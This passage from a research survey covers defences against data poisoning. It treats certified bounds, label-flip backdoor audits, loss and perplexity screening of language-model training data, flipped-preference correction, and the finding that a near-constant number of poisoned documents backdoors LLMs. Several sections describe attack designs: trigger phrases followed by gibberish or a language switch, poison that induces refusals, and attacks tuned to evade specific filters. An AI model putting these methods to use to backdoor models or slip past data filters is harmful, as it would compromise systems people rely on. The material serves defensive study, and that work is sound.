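In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that attacks designed to evade a loss filter can pass it, at least for linear classifiers with up to 3% poisoned data. Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. A certified defence instead gives an upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do.

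*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives an upper bound on a model's average loss on new, clean data when the defender removes outliers and trains on the rest. The attacker adds εn points to n clean ones and knows both the clean data and the defence. The bound does not show how many poisoned examples the filter will catch.

The argument compares the trained model with any fixed model θ. Training minimises the total loss over the clean and poisoned points, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of θ. Each poisoned point that passes the filter adds at most the largest loss that θ gives to any point the filter allows. Losses can't be negative, so the trained model's average loss on the clean points is at most

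U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean points + ε × largest loss of θ on any allowed point.

If θ has an average clean loss of 0.04 and a largest allowed loss of 1.5, then 3% poisoning gives a limit of 0.085. The limit holds for every θ, so the algorithm searches for the θ that minimises it.

Turning this into a limit on test loss requires three assumptions. First, the average loss on the clean training data must be close to the loss on new data. This fails for a network that has memorised its labels, because its training loss is near zero even if it predicts new examples badly. Second, the filter must do little harm by removing clean outliers. Third, the loss must be convex. Otherwise, an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum, and the trained model would no longer have the smallest total loss.

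Steinhardt and colleagues trained linear classifiers after filtering out points too far from the centre of their class. With 30% poisoning, they certified a test error of at most 7% for telling the digit 1 from 7, and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attack they tried on either task produced only 4% test error. On film reviews, however, 3% poisoning raised the error from 12% to 23%, because text with tens of thousands of word features gives the attacker far more ways to construct harmful examples.

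These results assume that the filter knows the true class centres. When it estimated them from the poisoned data instead, 30% poisoning raised the error on the two digits from 1% to 40%. With up to 5% poisoning, the digits could still be certified as safe. A filter based on the losses of a model trained on the poisoned data has the same weakness, because the attacker can influence the filter.

The calculation also requires the clean dataset, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for designing defences, not for guaranteeing the safety of a deployed model. It also reveals little about backdoors, because a model with a backdoor can have a very low average loss on ordinary inputs, which contain no trigger, and still produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appears.

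### Auditing labels with features that never saw them

FLIP, the attack described earlier, plants a backdoor by changing labels without altering any training images. In Dey and Islam's audit of defences against it, changing 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels made a ResNet-32 classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer.

For each image, one of Dey and Islam's tests finds the 20 most similar images and computes the share that have a different label. They changed only the features used to measure similarity. The table gives results for an attack meant to get dogs classified as cats. A random ranking would have an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of about 0.03.

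| Features | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.967 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 |

DINOv2 is a public image network trained without labels, so the false labels could not affect its features. The last row is a control, since a defender with the correct labels would not need an audit. It has the same architecture as the first row, so the first row's poor result comes from fitting the false labels rather than from a general weakness of the network's features. As the network learns to label certain dogs as cats, it moves them towards the cats in its feature space, where their neighbours have the same label.

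The poisoned network's loss (AUC 0.757) did better than the neighbour test on that network's features. The loss therefore retained some information about which labels were hard to fit after the features had lost nearly all of it. However, frozen features help only when a test compares an example with its label. Activation clustering, which ignores individual labels and looks for a separate cluster within each class, fell from an AUC of 0.903 on the poisoned features to 0.122 on the frozen ones.

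Dey and Islam also retrained the network after each audit and measured how often the attack still worked. The prototype test in the next table compares an image with the average features of each class, and asks whether another class matches better than the labelled one. Its trimmed version recomputes each average without the least typical fifth of the class. All four methods used the frozen features and removed 2,728 images each, but not the same ones:

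| Method, dog-to-cat attack | AUC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype test | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype test | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

When no examples were removed, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. A network trained on correct labels made the same mistake 6.1% of the time, because some dogs look like cats. The two methods with the highest AUC left the models most vulnerable to the attack. This makes sense because deletion depends only on the top of the ranking. Average precision predicted attack success much better, but not perfectly. The trimmed prototype test had the higher average precision but left a slightly higher attack success, although the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

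On the truck-to-deer attack, the trimmed prototype test reduced attack success to 0.2% by deleting 6% of the data. SPECTRE, an established defence that searches the poisoned network's own features, had to delete 20% of every class to reach 1.0%. The difference between the two attacks seems to depend on how alike the classes are. Dey and Islam used the frozen features to count how many images of the first class could be given the second class's label without contradicting most of their neighbours' labels. They found 265 such dogs and no such trucks. Two other pairs of classes had counts of 72 and 82, and about a quarter of the attacks on them still succeeded after the audit. Only one pair with a count of zero went through the full test, so this is weak evidence that the count predicts where the audit will work.

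An attacker who knows which test the defender uses changes the ranking again. When the attack on dogs and cats was designed to evade the prototype test, that test found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour test found 58.5% of them. But avoiding detection had already weakened the attack considerably. Deleting 5% of the data lowered its success rate by only another 4 to 5 percentage points, to between 14 and 24%. In one of these comparisons, catching 45% of the false labels instead of 28% made no clear difference to the retrained model.

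All the experiments used CIFAR-10, one network design, one working trigger and one number of false labels. DINOv2 already separates CIFAR-10 classes well, with 96.3% accuracy from nearest neighbours alone, and Dey and Islam did not test images unlike those DINOv2 learned from, such as medical scans. Their adaptive attacker could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to, so a stronger attacker might do better. Dey and Islam tested only deleting suspicious examples, and suggest trying relabelling them or giving them less weight next. The audit takes little computation, since extracting the frozen features took about 8% as long as training the network once.

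## Loss-based detection in language-model training data

Most of the experiments so far used examples with one label each. A language model trains on text in which every word is a target, so a single document has hundreds of losses, and only a few of them may relate to the corruption.

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. The token loss is the cross-entropy of one such prediction. The sequence loss is the average over the T tokens of a text s,

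ℓ(s) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}),

and perplexity is exp(ℓ(s)). Perplexity and sequence loss always rank texts in the same order. Here are made-up token losses for a sentence with a true and a false ending:

| Ending | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Last word | Full stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
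| Sydney | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The false word raises the perplexity of the sentence from 4.5 to 6.7. In a 500-token document, the same error would raise the average loss by only 0.006, enough to increase a perplexity of 10.00 to 10.06. That increase is much smaller than the ordinary variation between documents. Using the highest token loss instead of the average would not help, because the token with the highest loss is "Australia", which is correct but hard to predict.

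Averaging over shorter passages is a compromise. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each text into two chunks and uses the higher of their perplexities and the difference between them, because whole-text perplexity proved ineffective. The method screens documents that a model retrieves while answering, not training data, but the averaging problem is the same. Splitting a text in two can expose a long incoherent passage but is unlikely to expose a single false word.

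In instruction tuning, where a model trains on requests paired with responses, the loss often covers only the response tokens. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of 12 language models and found that attacks succeeded much less often when the training loss also covered the request. This result concerns training rather than detection, but a detector can also use at least two losses for an instruction example, one over the response alone and one that includes the request. If the trigger is in the request, a response-only score leaves out the losses on the trigger's own tokens.

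### Text seen once, repeatedly or for several epochs

During pretraining, a language model trains on most of its documents only once. The training loop computes the loss on each of these documents before using it to update the parameters, so memorising the document cannot have lowered its loss. Pretraining therefore produces something close to a held-out loss for each one, without extra training runs.

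These losses come from a model that keeps improving, so documents from the first week of training have higher losses than similar ones from the last. Subtracting the batch's average loss, much as O2U-Net subtracts the epoch's average, would remove most of this difference. The more serious problem is that the model may have trained on the same false claim in other documents. A popular misconception can therefore have a lower loss than an accurate report of an obscure fact.

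When text is repeated in the training data, only the loss on the first copy is unaffected by memorisation. A defender who can recognise exact copies can use that loss and ignore the rest. Paraphrases are harder to recognise, so a false story that appears on many websites will tend to look less suspicious each time the model trains on a new version.

Fine-tuning for several epochs on a small dataset again leads the model to fit wrong labels. In the fitted text classifiers described earlier, the final loss separated wrong labels from correct ones only slightly better than chance. First-epoch losses and cross-validation are still useful in this setting.

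### Label errors in text

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tested a very simple method on labelled text. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the training split, computed its loss on each item of a separate test or validation split, and checked the items from highest to lowest loss. A second version averaged the predicted probabilities of three such models.

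To test on errors that people had really made, the study replaced 5% of the labels in two benchmarks with labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final choice. For a third benchmark, it used the majority vote of crowd workers, which differed from expert labels for 20% of the words. The table gives the average precision. Checking every film and product review would have cost too much. The figures for those reviews therefore cover only the top of the ranking, so they are comparable only within a row.

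| Text | Confident learning | Loss, one model | Loss, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), real errors | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Amazon reviews, real errors | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Legal documents, non-expert labels | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Words in tweets, 5% errors | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Words in tweets, crowd majority | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Pairs of sentences, 5% errors | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

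The comparison is not quite fair to confident learning, which was used with much simpler models. When Chong and colleagues applied it to the same three pretrained models, it flagged almost the same items as the plain loss, so the gain came from the better models. Across 13 language models, those with a lower loss on the task were better at finding errors.

The crowd majority is the exception in the table. A random ranking would score 0.20 on it and 0.05 on the other tweets, so 0.48 is a much smaller improvement over chance than 0.68. The crowd's mistakes were systematic, and the models had learned them from the training split. In general, the losses of human errors overlapped with those of correct labels much more than the losses of artificial errors did.

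Chong and colleagues also corrected a figure from the study of test-set errors described earlier. They had new workers recheck the 1,310 film reviews that confident learning had flagged, with stricter safeguards against careless answers. The number confirmed as wrong fell from 725 to 541, which lowered the precision from 55% to 41%. A majority agreed on a replacement label for only 183. Flagging the same number of reviews by the three models' loss gave a precision of 69%.

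No single method has clearly replaced this ranking. The label-swap test addresses a different case, in which the model has already fitted the labels. For open-ended responses, which have no fixed set of labels, some recent work uses another language model to judge each example directly.

### Flipped preferences

Language models also train on preferences. An annotator compares two responses to the same request and chooses the better one. A reward model gives each response a score r, and its loss on the pair is

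ℓ = −log σ(m), where m = r_chosen − r_rejected and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

Here σ(m) is the predicted probability that an annotator makes this choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself. It sets r to a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability when preference training began.

Flipping a preference changes the sign of m. If m is 3, the loss is 0.05 with the right label and 3.05 with the wrong one, and the difference between the two losses always equals m. A flip is therefore visible only when the model scores the two responses clearly differently. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69 with either label.

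As with ambiguous pictures, a high loss can also mean that annotators honestly disagree. If 70% of people prefer the first response, a model that has learned this proportion has a loss of 1.20 on the minority choice. If 95% prefer it, the loss is 3.00. But if 20% of the recorded preferences in the 95% case are flipped at random, the first response is preferred in only 77% of the data, and the loss on the minority choice falls to 1.47, close to the 1.20 produced by honest disagreement in clean data.

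*PLC-DPO* (2026) treats ties separately from flips. With 20% of the preferences flipped, its estimated probability of a flip averaged 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others, and its AUC for detecting flips was 0.731. Errors in the original labels may partly explain the low AUC. An independent reward model ranked 22.9% of 8,000 supposedly clean pairs in the opposite order to their labels. Flipping a label that was already wrong corrects it, so if a share e of the original labels is wrong, even a perfect detector of wrong labels would have an AUC of only 1 − e for finding the flips. That limit would be 0.77 here if all of the 22.9% were wrong, which is unlikely.

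Reversing the labels that a model disagrees with can help even when the number of wrong labels is unknown. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels of 25% of the pairs in a dialogue dataset and 20% in a summarisation dataset. DPO then produced better models on both, so the reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. *RLTHF* also found that wrong labels were mixed in with pairs that are hard to judge, as the losses above would suggest.

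### Correction by perplexity

PerpCorrect, a method from Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, compares the perplexities of the two responses:

PPLDiff = log PPL(request + chosen response) − log PPL(request + rejected response).

A high value is suspicious, because it means that the model finds the rejected response more likely. This works only if the model already has some idea of what people prefer. With a model that had no preference training, flipped and correct pairs had the same distribution of PPLDiff, centred on zero. Kong and colleagues therefore first train a surrogate model on about 50 pairs that are known to be correct, and then repeat the following steps:

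1. Compute PPLDiff for every pair in the noisy dataset.
2. Fit two normal distributions, with means −μ and μ and the same standard deviation s.
3. Add the pairs with the lowest values to the surrogate's training data, along with those with the highest values after reversing their labels.

The means are symmetric because flipping a pair changes only the sign of PPLDiff. In the end, the method reverses every pair above the point where the two weighted densities cross. If ε is the estimated share of flipped pairs, this point is

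s² log((1 − ε)/ε) / (2μ).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs are flipped and μ and s are both 1. The cut is then at 0.69. It corrects 124 of the flipped pairs and wrongly reverses 36 of the others, leaving 112 wrong labels. If further rounds raise μ to 2, only about 17 wrong labels remain. However, mistakes in the early rounds go into the surrogate's training data, as in other methods that learn from their own selections.

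When 10 to 40% of preferences were flipped, Llama2-7B models trained on the corrected data predicted preferences better than models trained with ordinary DPO or with two noise-resistant versions of it. The flips were random, so the experiment does not show how the method handles errors that annotators share.

One of those noise-resistant losses, rDPO, doesn't try to find the flipped pairs at all. It replaces the loss ℓ(m) with

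((1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

If each pair is flipped with probability ε, the expected value of this expression is the loss on the true preference, because the terms in ℓ(−m) cancel. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) takes a similar approach. On a dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, it raised the win rate from 69.7% with a standard reward model to 72.6%. With 20% flipped, the two were almost level, at 78.3% and 78.9%. Moderate random noise does limited damage here, so removing it gains little.

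A single noise rate is still a crude assumption. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the pair. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins, which included a disproportionate share of the flipped pairs. Its method outperformed other noise-resistant methods both when flips were random and when they favoured shorter responses.

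### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Pretraining data come largely from the public web, where anyone can publish a document. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models trained on proportionally more text.

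Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The last column of this table shows what a filter would delete if it removed 1% of the data:

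| Parameters | Training tokens | Share in the 250 documents | Tokens in 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 120 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 400 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1.4 billion |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2.6 billion |

If the score doesn't distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones, deleting the highest-scoring 1% removes two or three of the 250 poisoned documents on average, whatever the size of the dataset. To leave no more than 100, the filter has to remove at least 150, or 60%. A filter that removes a fixed share of the data can still do this for a large model if the poisoned documents rank high enough, but it discards more clean text as the dataset grows.

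Checking a fixed number of documents by hand scales worse. Suppose ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,700 tokens, and 0.01% of them have a higher loss than the poisoned ones. About 700 clean documents would then rank above the poisoned ones in the smallest dataset and about 15,000 in the largest.

Souly and colleagues used perplexity to measure how garbled the model's output was. They did not test per-example loss or use perplexity to screen the training documents, and they leave data filtering to future work. A loss filter might well catch this particular poison. Its random tokens come from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000, so even after the model had learned the backdoor, their average loss could not fall below about 12.2 unless it memorised the documents. If the ordinary text had a loss of 2.5 and made up just over a quarter of the document, the sequence loss would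 be about 9.5. However, real web data contain plenty of strange text, and Souly and colleagues warn that searching for high-perplexity tokens can cause false alarms.

Fluent poisoned text should be harder to detect from its loss. In another experiment, the text after the trigger switched from English to German. For a model that has learned both languages, most of the extra loss would fall on a few tokens at the switch, because the German sentences that follow would be fairly easy to predict. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

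Fine-tuning attacks also needed a roughly constant number of poisoned examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The poisoning rate needed therefore fell from several per cent to less than 0.1% as the dataset grew. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code.

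### Filters for instruction data

Some recent tests of filters on instruction data don't use loss. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that read like ordinary requests and answers. Most configurations detected none of these examples.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested perplexity as a filter for fine-tuning data that contained written-out reasoning, using 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples. A threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, so at that threshold the filter did no better than chance.

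Averaging over tokens could also hide poison made of refusals. The poisoned examples in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) teach a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic. The paper argues that this takes a smaller change to the model than teaching it new answers, because a refusal depends mainly on its first few tokens. Those tokens may be surprising after a harmless request, but the rest of a standard refusal is easy to predict, so the sequence loss may not be high. The paper suggests checking refusals by hand but describes this as impractical at scale.

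No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether losses from the first epoch of fine-tuning can identify poisoned instruction data, or whether losses recorded when the model first processes each document can identify the poisoned ones in a pretraining run like those of Souly and colleagues.
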